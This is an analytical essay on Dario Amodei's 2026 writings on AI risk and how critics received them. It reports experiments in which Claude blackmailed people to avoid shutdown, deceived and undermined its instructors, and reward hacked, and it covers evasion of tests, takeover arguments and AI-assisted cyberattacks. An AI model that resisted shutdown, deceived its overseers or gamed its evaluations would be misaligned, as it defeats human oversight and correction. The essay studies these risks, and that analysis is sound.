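He uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and, more loosely, any quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He complains, without naming anyone, that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the loudest, borrowed their language from religion and science fiction, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks they provoked a backlash, so that by 2026 politicians were focusing on AI's opportunities just as the danger was getting closer. He borrows from science fiction himself. Two of his headings come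 from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, and near the end he imagines thousands of planets where a species learns to make sand think.

He concedes that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and that some of the dangers may never appear. He says he doesn't mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood" about anything in the essay. This understates his confidence, since he later makes a strong prediction about jobs.

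Under the third rule, which concerns remedies, Amodei wants laws to be simple and to impose the smallest burden that works. Companies can take voluntary steps at little risk to anyone else, but laws impose costs on people who doubt the danger, and he allows that some of them may be right. He cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company repeatedly drew lines that seemed important in advance but turned out to be silly. He also sees a decent chance that much stronger action will become necessary, once there is better evidence of a concrete and imminent danger.

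### The country of geniuses

In Amodei's thought experiment, a new country of 50 million geniuses appears around 2027, and they think ten times as fast as people in neighbouring countries. That speed is the bottom of the 10- to 100-fold range in his definition of powerful AI. He expects that a competent national security adviser would call the country the worst threat in a century, "possibly ever".

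He bases the date on a decade of smooth improvement in AI abilities as developers added computing power, and on recent progress in coding. Three years earlier, models could barely write a line of code, and now some of the best engineers he knows hand over nearly all their coding to them. He sees a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. His earliest date is about a year later than it was in October 2024, when he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026.

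### Whether AI would seek power

Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Its citizens would have no bodies, but they could take control of self-driving cars, speed up the design of robots, and manipulate or pay people to act for them. His argument therefore depends on whether AI systems would ever choose to do this, and he rejects two confident answers.

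Some people think AI can't turn on humans, because developers train it to do what people ask. They argue that an AI has no more source for a murderous impulse than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei, who believes that the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun holds this view, replies that models have already flattered users, developed obsessions, deceived people and hacked the software meant to test them, although no developer wanted any of this.

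Others think powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Their argument, at least 20 years old, is that developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and having more power helps with almost all of them. They conclude that the model will learn a general tendency to seek power, or a way of reasoning that reliably leads to power-seeking. It will then treat the real world as just another task and seek power there too, and humanity will lose control or die as a side effect.

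Amodei objects that this treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. It assumes that a model has one narrow goal and works out the best means of achieving it. He says Anthropic's research shows that models are messier than that. They first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, and in doing so they pick up many humanlike personas. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas. It can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from its goals alone.

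He accepts a more moderate argument, which is that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models learn to handle longer tasks, and some will be destructive. A model might absorb the many stories in which AI rebels. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it must eliminate the other players. It might also have the personality of an evil mastermind without having calculated that power would be useful.

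This version of the argument doesn't rely on any single mechanism, which makes it harder to refute but also makes the size of the danger hard to estimate. Amodei calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability" but offers no measurement. He has evidence of odd behaviour, but much less evidence about whether it will grow with a model's abilities or shrink as training improves. The step from harming individuals to threatening humanity depends mostly on which of these happens.

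### What Claude did in the laboratory

Amodei supports the moderate argument with three of Anthropic's experiments on Claude:

- Researchers gave it training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. It then deceived and undermined Anthropic employees who gave it instructions.
- They told it that it was about to be shut down. It sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from the other major developers often did the same.
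- They told it not to "reward hack", meaning exploit loopholes in how a task is scored, but trained it where such loopholes existed. It exploited them, then began behaving destructively in other ways.

Amodei attributes the third case to Claude deciding that it must be a "bad person" and acting accordingly. The researchers reversed the instruction, asking Claude to reward hack whenever it could because this would help them understand the training environments. The new instruction doesn't prevent cheating, but cheating is no longer disobedience, and the wider bad behaviour went away.

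That the model decided it was a bad person is an interpretation, since nobody can observe such a decision. It has some support, because when the researchers changed what the cheating meant, the consequences changed too. In a footnote, Amodei offers a hypothesis that would explain it, which is that the mechanisms that drive Claude may have arisen as ways to simulate characters, such as predicting what someone in a novel will say next. If so, researchers should be able to find something like psychological traits inside a model, and he says Anthropic is working on ways to test this.

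Critics say such experiments entrap the model by putting it in a situation where bad behaviour is the logical response. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers notice only afterwards. For example, a model learns in training to obey people and avoid certain acts, but it may also learn that people commit those acts all the time. The reward hacking result is the strongest support for his reply, because it came from environments that Anthropic actually used to train its models.

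Another objection is that many AI systems could keep one another in check, as people do. Amodei doubts this because people vary far more than AI systems do. Companies use similar training methods, which may fail in the same way at the same time, and most systems may eventually derive from a handful of underlying models. He also argues that even a few bad copies of a model could do great damage with weapons that are easier to use than to defend against.

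A third group trusts companies to catch misalignment by testing models before release. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. In another study, researchers altered a test model's internal activity to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, and it behaved worse.

These replies are reasonable, but together they leave very little evidence that could reassure him. Bad behaviour in a contrived test counts as a warning, while a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Amodei insists in a footnote that an honest search for evidence must be able to find a lack of danger. By his own account, finding it would probably require looking inside the model, which nobody can yet do reliably enough.

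### Defences against loss of control

Amodei's main defence is to give Claude a good character. By 2026 Anthropic had replaced the ten or so written principles of its 2022 research with a long document, called a constitution, that explains the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Amodei compares it to a letter from a dead parent, sealed until the child grows up. He believes that training Claude to have a particular identity carries over to unfamiliar situations better than giving it a list of prohibitions. His goal for 2026 was for Claude to "almost never" go against the spirit of the constitution. He gave no figure for this, so nobody can say exactly whether Anthropic achieved it.

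The second defence is interpretability, as an independent check on whether the model has developed the intended character. The third is to monitor models in use and publish what goes wrong. Anthropic issues a report, often hundreds of pages long, with each new model, and Amodei says the effort could have gone into making money instead.

The fourth is legislation, because a company's own precautions can't protect people from less careful companies. He cites some companies' negligence over sexualised images of children as a reason to doubt they would handle a harder problem well. Yet he asks only for transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and hopes that companies' disclosures will show whether stronger rules are necessary. That approach works only if the evidence arrives before the damage, and he had just explained why it might not, since a model clever enough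 to be dangerous may also be clever enough to pass its tests. He is still optimistic about the measures as a whole, and worries most about the least responsible companies.

### Ability and motive

Amodei next assumes that AI does what people tell it and asks what the worst people would do with it. He repeats the argument he made to Lex Fridman in 2024, that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill on a huge scale, and adds that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology and a stable temperament. A disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the discipline, and AI could give such a person a virologist's skill.

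There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher thought to have sent anthrax through the post in 2001. Evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated also seems to contradict the claim that skill and malice rarely coincide. Amodei answers that if an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, even if few skilled people want to do harm. He argues that crimes that take little skill, like school shootings, are a better guide to what unskilled people would do with a more destructive weapon.

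Biology worries him most because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defending against it requires people to detect it, make vaccines and distribute them to huge populations very quickly. He mainly fears that a model will coach an ordinary person for weeks or months and fix each failure along the way, much as technical support helps a customer with a computer problem. He is less concerned that it will recite a dangerous fact. More advanced AI might also help someone create "mirror life", organisms built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in all known life. Existing enzymes might be unable to digest these organisms, so in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades.

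Sceptics said in 2023 that all the information models had about such weapons was already on Google. Amodei repeats that some key steps never were. The sceptics then said that models couldn't help someone actually acquire a weapon. He answers that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models doubled or tripled the chance of success in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues later reported a randomised trial of models from the same period, which gave a lower estimate. The trial's margin of error allows for a doubling but not a tripling, at least for novices doing laboratory work, though Amodei's figure may refer to different tasks.

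He thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that people who could carry out a biological attack might not want to. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and may take more patience than most disturbed people have. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after the ability becomes widespread. But he considers lack of motive flimsy protection, because the kinds of violence people choose change and organised terrorists can be very patient. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports his view. It had the motive, and a senior member trained in virology tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed because he lacked expertise and resources.

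His remedies begin with the filters that Anthropic runs on its models' answers. He worries that companies will drop such filters one after another, because each saves money by doing so while the public bears the risk, so he thinks a law aimed at biological weapons may soon be justified. He would also require firms that make DNA to order to screen for pathogens. An MIT study found that 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He is usually sceptical of international agreements on AI, but sees some hope for one on biological weapons, because dictators don't want epidemics either. He also recommends better air purification, faster vaccines and government guarantees to buy protective equipment in an emergency, though he expects less from these.

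### Why work might not recover

In the essay, Amodei defends his already well-known forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He starts with the history of farming. Better ploughs first made farmers more productive, and their wages rose. Threshing machines then took over parts of the job, which made the remaining human work even more valuable. Eventually machines did nearly everything and farm employment collapsed, but people moved to factories and later to offices. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and a few per cent do now, but the change did not cause mass unemployment.

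He would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course, for four reasons:

- It is advancing faster than people can retrain or change jobs.
- It covers most kinds of thinking at once. Someone who loses a first job in finance could normally try consulting or law, but AI may affect all three, along with any new jobs that appear.
- It seems to rise from the bottom of the ability range to the top. People can learn new skills, but they can't easily become more intelligent, so he fears a jobless or very badly paid "underclass".
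- Developers close its gaps quickly. Earlier machines left some of the task to people, whereas AI companies look for each weakness and train the next model to remove it.

The last reason matters most because it removes the part of a job in which people could otherwise specialise. McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, later gave this point a different emphasis, attributing the absence of visible job losses to AI's uneven abilities. Amodei had written in a footnote that such unevenness "may not ultimately matter". The two views are compatible if the gaps are real but temporary, in which case the forecast depends on how long they last.

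Amodei considers several ways in which people might keep their jobs. Businesses may adopt AI slowly, but he says he allowed for that in the five-year range. Physical work may last longer, though he expects AI to improve robots too. He is less sure about jobs that benefit from a human touch, and notes that his sister found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy. Economists would also point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. He replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even small costs of dealing with people could outweigh the gain, and that wages could be very low even if they didn't.

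He also fears that extreme wealth will give a few people control of government once everyone else has lost the economic leverage he had described to Axios. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US output in his time, equivalent to about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei imagines a company earning revenue of $3 trillion a year and personal fortunes in the trillions. In a footnote, he calculates the revenue by supposing that the company does a quarter of all labour, which is worth about $60 trillion a year, at a fifth of the human price (60 × 0.25 × 0.2 = $3 trillion).

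### Remedies, and the founders' pledge

Amodei wants better and faster data on which jobs AI is affecting, and Anthropic publishes some from its own customers. He hopes to steer those customers towards doing more with the same staff rather than cutting staff. Companies could also move employees to new roles and, in a much richer world, perhaps keep paying them long after their work has stopped having economic value. He thinks governments will eventually have to redistribute the gains through progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies. He warns billionaires that if they don't support a good version of such a tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

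Of the remedies Amodei proposes, philanthropy would cost him the most. He writes that all of Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company has promised to match them. He doesn't say when the founders will pay or who will receive the money. He adds that people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give up power as well as wealth. The pledge covers only wealth, however, and the cofounders now hold a narrow majority of the company's votes.

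Amodei sees all of this as a way to gain time, because he expects that AI will eventually be able to do everything. He hopes that by then it will be able to help redesign the economy.

He treats indirect effects much more briefly. Rapid progress in biology might let people alter human intelligence, making some of those altered unstable or hungry for power. AI companions might become addictive, start new religions, or direct every hour of people's lives, leaving them comfortable but not free. People might also struggle to find a purpose once their work has no economic value. He mainly proposes using trustworthy AI to help anticipate these problems, which assumes the other dangers are under control.

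### Why he ruled out slowing down

In his conclusion, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no way to persuade those countries or to enforce an agreement.

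He did see room for "a slight moderation". He thought democracies could use export controls on chips and chip-making machines to delay authoritarian rivals by a few years at most, then use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. The plan depends on the lead lasting. He admitted that US policymakers had largely rejected even this. AI is worth so much money, he wrote, that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain it at all.

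### How much space each danger gets

The main text is about 116,500 characters long, and the notes add about 15,000. The table leaves out the notes, but including them would change it little because each of the four main dangers has between 8 and 11 of the 46 notes.

| Part | Characters | Share | How Amodei describes his concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 14,900 | 13% | |
| Loss of control | 27,500 | 24% | A real risk, but not inevitable "or even probable, from first principles" |
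| Misuse for destruction | 19,400 | 17% | A serious risk of a major attack within a few years of its becoming possible |
| Power seizure | 20,100 | 17% | "Likely substantially more" worrying than destruction |
| Economic disruption | 23,400 | 20% | Would bet strongly against an ordinary recovery |
| Indirect effects | 4,300 | 4% | Mostly unknown |
| Closing | 6,800 | 6% | |

The amount of text he gives each danger doesn't closely match how much he says it worries him. Power seizure and destruction get almost the same space, though he says one worries him substantially more than the other. Cyberattacks get a paragraph of about 950 characters, less than 1% of the text, though he also mentions them as a weapon for a rogue AI or a hostile state. The ranking of the main dangers by length also depends partly on how he divided them. About 5,500 characters of the section on economic disruption concern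 the political power of the very rich. Counting those under power seizure instead would raise its share to 22% and leave economic disruption with 15%.

The sections' lengths more likely reflect how much Amodei felt he had to argue. On loss of control he was answering both people who think it impossible and people who think it certain, and on jobs he was answering a year of criticism. He could be briefer about dictatorship because few readers need convincing that it is bad. He writes that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him, and he describes refusing to sell chips to China as perhaps the most important single action available. On loss of control, the only legal requirement he asks for is disclosure. The essay gives loss of control the most space but proposes its strongest remedy for power seizure, and Amodei does not say which of the two he fears more.

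### What had changed since March 2023

Much of what looks new beside *Core Views*, the company's first full statement, had already appeared elsewhere.

| Subject | *Core Views*, March 2023 | Essay, January 2026 | First prominent appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that matches or exceeds people | Perhaps within about a decade | Perhaps within one or two years | *Core Views* |
| Models that deceive their testers | Expected in more capable systems | Reported from experiments | *Core Views*, as a prediction |
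| Biological weapons | Absent | The most serious form of misuse | Senate testimony, July 2023 |
| Power seizure | A phrase about "power structures" | A full part, with likely culprits named | *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 |
| Job losses | Mentioned without a figure | Half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | Axios interview, May 2025 |
| Halting AI | A possible response if safety proved very hard | "Untenable" | *Core Views* |

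The idea that misalignment comes from a model's character is a bigger change. In 2023 Anthropic worried mainly about very capable systems whose goals conflicted with human interests. By 2026 Amodei was at least as concerned about models' personalities, and the constitution had become the first safeguard.

Amodei had also become more hopeful. Anthropic's 2023 post began by saying "we aren't confident it will go well", and Olah said at the time that his colleagues gave roughly equal weight to every level of difficulty, including hopeless. In 2026 Amodei wrote that if people acted decisively and carefully, "our odds are good". That statement is compatible with the 25% chance of disaster he had given Axios four months earlier, though it sounds very different.

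The parts of the 2026 essay on destruction and power seizure make up a third of its length and are almost entirely about malicious people. Matuschak had observed that the 2023 post left such people out.

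## How the January 2026 essay was received

Some of the harshest replies to *The Adolescence of Technology* came from people who fear AI more than Amodei does. They thought he had played down the danger and insulted those who describe it plainly. Other critics accused him of advertising his company or of worrying about the wrong things. A legal scholar liked the restraint of his proposed remedies, but safety advocates disliked it.

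### The quarrel over "doomerism"

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called Amodei's essay good in many respects. He found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, and it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. But he objected to the word "doomerism", which he considered a slur that lowers the standing of anyone much more worried than Amodei without answering their arguments. Amodei had complained that such people sound like science fiction. Mowshowitz replied that Amodei himself had suggested longer lives might make people unstable or hungry for power, which he considered far more like science fiction than anything they had prominently said.

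Amodei had written that many people have thought about AI risk soberly for years, so he wasn't condemning everyone who worries about it. He didn't say whether his criticism applied to someone who argues soberly that catastrophe is very likely.

Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about why politicians lost interest in AI risk. Amodei blames sensational advocates, while Mowshowitz blames a coordinated campaign by economic interests and the passage of time, since people who haven't yet seen a disaster tend to decide that the warnings were overblown. Mowshowitz concedes that the 2023 pause letter was a mistake and that some proposed laws would have covered models that were too small. Both explanations could be true, and neither man offers evidence for favoring one over the other.

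Mowshowitz disliked the label "autonomy risks" too. He wrote that it "sounds very nice and civilized" and gives people who would rather not listen an easy excuse not to. Amodei says in the essay that AI could take over the world, but a reader who skims the headings could miss how bad he thinks the worst case is.

### Whether he attacked a straw man

Amodei wrote that the pessimists tacitly assume AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it "in a clean, consequentialist manner", choosing actions purely by their results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, called his claim a common misconception. Mowshowitz quotes the reply from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky: "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything."

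Yudkowsky was defending the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. He said theorists give it one goal because that is easier to explain. It could instead score each action by its expected results, as 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant clocks. More power would help it score higher either way. Mowshowitz went further and argued that even a non-consequentialist AI, one that followed rules or tried to be virtuous, might conclude that it ought to become more powerful.

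The straw man charge holds for part of Amodei's sentence. Yudkowsky is right that the argument doesn't need a single narrow goal. The assumption also isn't very well hidden, because MIRI's side has defended its position openly and at book length. But "coherent" and "consequentialist" are fair descriptions of Yudkowsky's own example, an agent that combines everything it wants into one score and then looks for the action that raises that score most. The two sides do disagree about whether capable AI will come to work like that. Amodei says that current models resemble collections of humanlike characters. Mowshowitz accepts this about current models but expects the complexity to fall away as they improve, as he thinks it does in people who become extremely good at something. Experiments on 2026 models can't settle which of them is right about later models.

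Critics made a similar complaint about the word "inevitably". One segment of *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira's interview with Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, covers what Shapira called the "inevitability" straw man. Some people may well be certain of doom, but showing that doom isn't certain doesn't refute someone who estimates its probability at 50%.

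Amodei went on to accept a more moderate argument for worrying about misalignment, so his unfairness to the pessimists didn't lead him to dismiss the danger. The unfairness matters more for his remedies, because if very capable systems usually seek power, it is risky to wait for evidence from weaker ones.

### The burden of proof

Stewart's best point came from comparing the essay with *Core Views*. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Stewart told Amodei, "You flipped the burden of proof." In 2023 Anthropic wrote that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", and that it should therefore assume it might be in one until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

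Amodei's 2026 sentence is partly defensible because it is about laws that would bind people who doubt the danger, whereas the 2023 rule was about how Anthropic should think. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence before coercing others. But *Core Views* had also promised to "sound the alarm" in a pessimistic scenario so that institutions could act. If the signs are sudden and hard to spot, institutions that wait for concrete evidence may get it too late. So the standard for strong action rose, at least for governments, as Amodei came to believe powerful AI was closer.

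Mowshowitz also thought the essay's scenario stopped too early. He argued that a country of 50 million geniuses would immediately start building better AI, so it makes little sense to ask how people would live beside it for several years. In his interview with The New York Times, Amodei said that "the real world has a lot of limiters" and called talk of using a moon's worth of computing to make an "AI god" a little sensationalistic. That is a sensible reply about factories and clinical trials but a less convincing one about AI research, since Amodei wrote in the essay that one generation of AI might be building the next within a year or two.

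Mowshowitz was also struck that Amodei didn't suggest even preparing the means to slow AI down in an emergency. He guessed that Amodei felt unable to discuss the idea in public, so he treated the omission as poor evidence of what Amodei believed. Within five months, Favaro and Clark had called for that ability in an Anthropic report. By then Amodei had also written that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This fits Mowshowitz's guess, but Amodei may instead have changed his mind. In the June essay, he worried that governments' early steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

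### Whether it was advertising

Quartz said the essay read as a "positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the only company "worrying out loud". It allowed that the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Claude received a software update on the same day. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing motive, since AI companies release updates often. Quartz made a better point when it remarked that Amodei was himself "collecting revenue" inside what he calls "the trap", the trillions of dollars that make AI so hard to restrain.

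Quartz complained that Amodei wanted to be trusted to sell the technology and restrain it at the same time. Amodei had partly anticipated this criticism, though admitting a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. In a passage that Axios quoted, he lists AI companies among those that might seize power, admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say, and asks for close scrutiny of how they are governed.

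Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, suggested that AI leaders frighten investors to sell their products as the cure. Anthropic's restrained prospectus of October 2026 counts slightly against this. Kahn's more careful version of the argument doesn't require Amodei to be insincere. The work Anthropic does to keep Claude from causing a catastrophe also makes it more reliable and controllable, which business customers like. Kahn noticed that the essay often credits Claude's constitution with reducing various risks, though the constitution also sets Claude apart from its competitors. He concluded that the essay was "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy.

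In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejected the usual charge that Amodei stokes fear to slow his competitors, writing, "I don't buy it." She saw him as someone close to the technology who felt obliged to describe what was coming, and she credited him for conceding where he might be wrong. But a writer who wanted to win over sceptical readers would make the same concessions, so readers can't determine his motive from the prose.

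### Dates and jobs

Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away". Kahn reported this more strongly, as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". Mowshowitz noticed the "could", but he thought Amodei had been less careful elsewhere that month and expected people to criticise him if powerful AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of it arriving by then at under 10%.

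Kahn also checked Amodei's forecast from early 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn found this largely true of Anthropic but not of most other businesses, where the figure was about 20–40%. Amodei's forecasts about powerful AI could be wrong in the same way if he generalises from a company that adopts AI unusually fast.

Public Knowledge Project's unsigned note *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* lists five properties of the imagined country and calls three of them significant obstacles: being smarter than the best people in most fields, acting alone for long periods, and coordinating many copies. It adds that Amodei doesn't discuss whether models can generalise robustly or form an accurate picture of the world. The METR estimates that Clark cited in May 2026 suggest that models were already getting better at working alone, but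 the objection about generalisation is harder to test.

Few of these responses directly challenged the forecast about office jobs. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, came closest in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026). He complained that legislators kept repeating exaggerated claims to him, such as "the immediate demise of entire jobs", and cited Amodei's remark that businesses will adopt AI slowly. Amodei's forecast for office jobs already allowed for slow adoption, so Frazier was citing Amodei against an alarm that Amodei had done a lot to spread. Mowshowitz thought the section on jobs was too cautious, because the kind of AI the essay describes ought to transform the whole economy.

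### What critics found missing

*Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, a commentary from the University of Illinois Chicago's law library, accused Amodei of "selective blind spots" about the water and energy that data centres use, and said he dismissed such concerns as "tired old hot-button issues". The quotation doesn't support this, because Amodei used the phrase for whatever distracts US policymakers from AI risk, in a sentence that doesn't mention the environment. He did play down water use elsewhere in the essay, and Frazier thanked him for it. Water use also differs from the problems Amodei set out to discuss, which were ones that could end civilisation.

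The library's other, better criticism is that Amodei writes about competition between AI companies as if it were a natural force, when he and other executives choose to compete. He answers that others would carry on without Anthropic. That may be true, but every competitor can say the same, and he doesn't consider how much Anthropic speeds the others up by being near the front.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised Amodei's treatment of China. It argues that outsiders should fear aggressive countries, and that autocracy mainly endangers a country's own people. It also points out that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. He does not mention the United Nations either. Amodei could reply by pointing to his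 fear, stated in the essay, that a country with a lead in AI could use it to dominate others. But any country with the lead would pose that danger, as Mowshowitz observed when he named the United States as the most likely to try. Mowshowitz supported the restrictions on selling chips to China but still thought the hostile framing would do harm.

The same article wrongly says Amodei would leave inequality to the generosity of the rich. He wrote that a problem this large "will require government intervention" and proposed progressive taxes.

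### Readers who preferred the remedies

Kahn found some of the remedies more newsworthy than the dangers, which Amodei had been warning about for years. He singled out the founders' pledge, the duty to find new work for displaced employees, and the tax on AI companies' profits. He also pointed out that Anthropic was losing a great deal of money. The tax would therefore have cost it nothing at the time.

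Frazier liked the essay's rules about how to regulate. He agreed that laws should impose no more burden than necessary, and gave the example of bills in Utah and Washington that would make chatbot companies remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to a machine. He wrote that nobody knows whether these reminders help, and that users may learn to ignore every notice. He wanted such laws to expire unless legislators renewed them, and to fund research on whether they worked. He was less impressed by Amodei's exemption for smaller companies, because start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the cost of complying.

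Frazier would limit regulation to "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". Amodei asked for less proof, at least for transparency laws, which he wanted immediately so that they could produce the evidence. Frazier took up Amodei's argument for restraint more than his argument for urgency. Mowshowitz also noticed the argument for restraint, and complained that Anthropic had previously used it against laws that were already quite narrowly targeted.

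John Herrman of New York magazine wrote that without the parts about AI, the essay would read "like a social-democratic electoral platform" (quoted in jmason.ie, *Dario Amodei's Warnings About AI Are About Politics, Too*, 2026). The essay evidently allowed several political readings, perhaps deliberately, since it was meant to persuade people of different parties.

### What the press picked out

Axios received the essay before publication and put "massive job loss" at the top of its list of warnings, although jobs are the fourth of the essay's five categories. Loss of control, which gets the most space in the essay, has no item of its own on the list. Axios quoted the thought experiment about the country of geniuses, but mentioned Claude's attempt at blackmail only as something companies might be tempted to hide. According to Kahn, headlines about the essay also focused on the jobs forecast,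 although Amodei had made the same prediction at Davos a week earlier, when a speech by President Trump got far more coverage.

Other coverage emphasized different risks. Semafor listed AI seizing power, repressive states and biological weapons as the possible disasters, and left out jobs. Magee's headline, *Amodei Believes "AI-Enabled Autocracy" Could Be Imminent*, focused on dictatorship, an emphasis arguably closer to Amodei's own ranking than Axios's list was. Tax Research UK's *The problem with AI is it just does not care* (2026) called the essay "rambling" and took its main point to be that AI was gaining power before society had the institutions to handle it.

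*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* wrongly reported that biological weapons were the threat Amodei feared most. He called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" when comparing ways of causing mass destruction, but he ranked the seizure of power above all of them. The mistake was easy to make because Axios had quoted the line without that context.

### Reach

Amodei wrote the essay to "jolt people awake", but these reactions are poor evidence of whether it did. They come mostly from journalists, campaigners and specialists who were already writing about AI, and they reveal little about what officials, rival laboratories or the Chinese government thought of it. Frazier doubted that many ordinary people would read 38 pages. A summary on X, which presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes, had about 3 million views by the time Mowshowitz wrote, but views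 don't show how many people read the summary or the essay.

Far more people saw a warning from a junior employee than saw Amodei's essay. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his post about AI ending humanity passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Mrinank Sharma had left the company's safeguards team two weeks after the essay came out, and his warning that "the world is in peril" got roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. Axios noted that Amodei and others had been giving it similar warnings for years, and credited Coxon's tone and timing for the response to his post.

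## From transparency to a call to slow down, June–November 2026

In January 2026 Amodei asked for laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, and he dismissed slowing AI down as untenable. By the end of November he wanted the US government to be able to block dangerous models, including those used only inside a company, and to limit how quickly AI could help build its successors. He explained the change in three essays, published in June, September and November. Cyberattacks were the main reason for the first essay, and loss of control was the main reason for the other two.

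### The rise of cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic said Claude did 80–90% of the work, but that only a few of the attacks succeeded and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. This was misuse, since people had chosen the targets and misled the model about what it was doing. Amodei's January essay still gave cyberattacks only one paragraph.

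Claude Mythos Preview had a much larger effect. Anthropic unveiled the model in April 2026 but declined to release it publicly because, Scientific American reported, it considered the model too good at finding software flaws. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that such models could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. In January he had worried less about cyberattacks, partly because he thought defenders had a good chance of keeping up. A model this good at finding flaws makes that less certain, although defenders can use it too.

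Amodei now put cybersecurity first among the dangers that models should be tested for, ahead of biological weapons, seemingly because cyber risks had already arrived. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after. But he repeated in a footnote that a biological attack could be far worse than a cyberattack and harder to defend against.

### Tests and the power to block a release

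The June essay compares politics to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei writes that until recently safety advocates could see powerful AI coming but couldn't convince most policymakers. The advocates therefore asked for measures that would keep options open, such as transparency laws and better data on jobs.

He also preferred disclosure to stricter rules because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early might miss the worst of them. As in January, he cites Anthropic's own scaling policy as an example. He now adds that requirements that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A law is also harder to revise than a company's own policy.

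By June he thought the risks were "clearly here". His new model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. He proposed that:

- A qualified outside body should test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.
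- The government should be able to block a model that presents an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas, with protections against political favouritism.
- Companies should guard their models against theft, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and promptly report serious incidents.

Axios reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

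These proposals were less new than the essay suggests. In July 2023 Amodei had asked the Senate for a law that would keep models off the market until they passed safety tests. The June essay describes transparency as the approach Anthropic settled on in those years and doesn't mention that he had once asked for more. He had returned to an earlier position, but he now had working models as evidence and named two more risks, cyberattacks and automated research.

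In January he had hoped that transparency laws would produce the evidence for stronger rules, but the main evidence he cited in June was a model his own company had built and chosen to describe. This supports his complaint that legislation is too slow and also shows how much the public still depended on what companies disclosed voluntarily.

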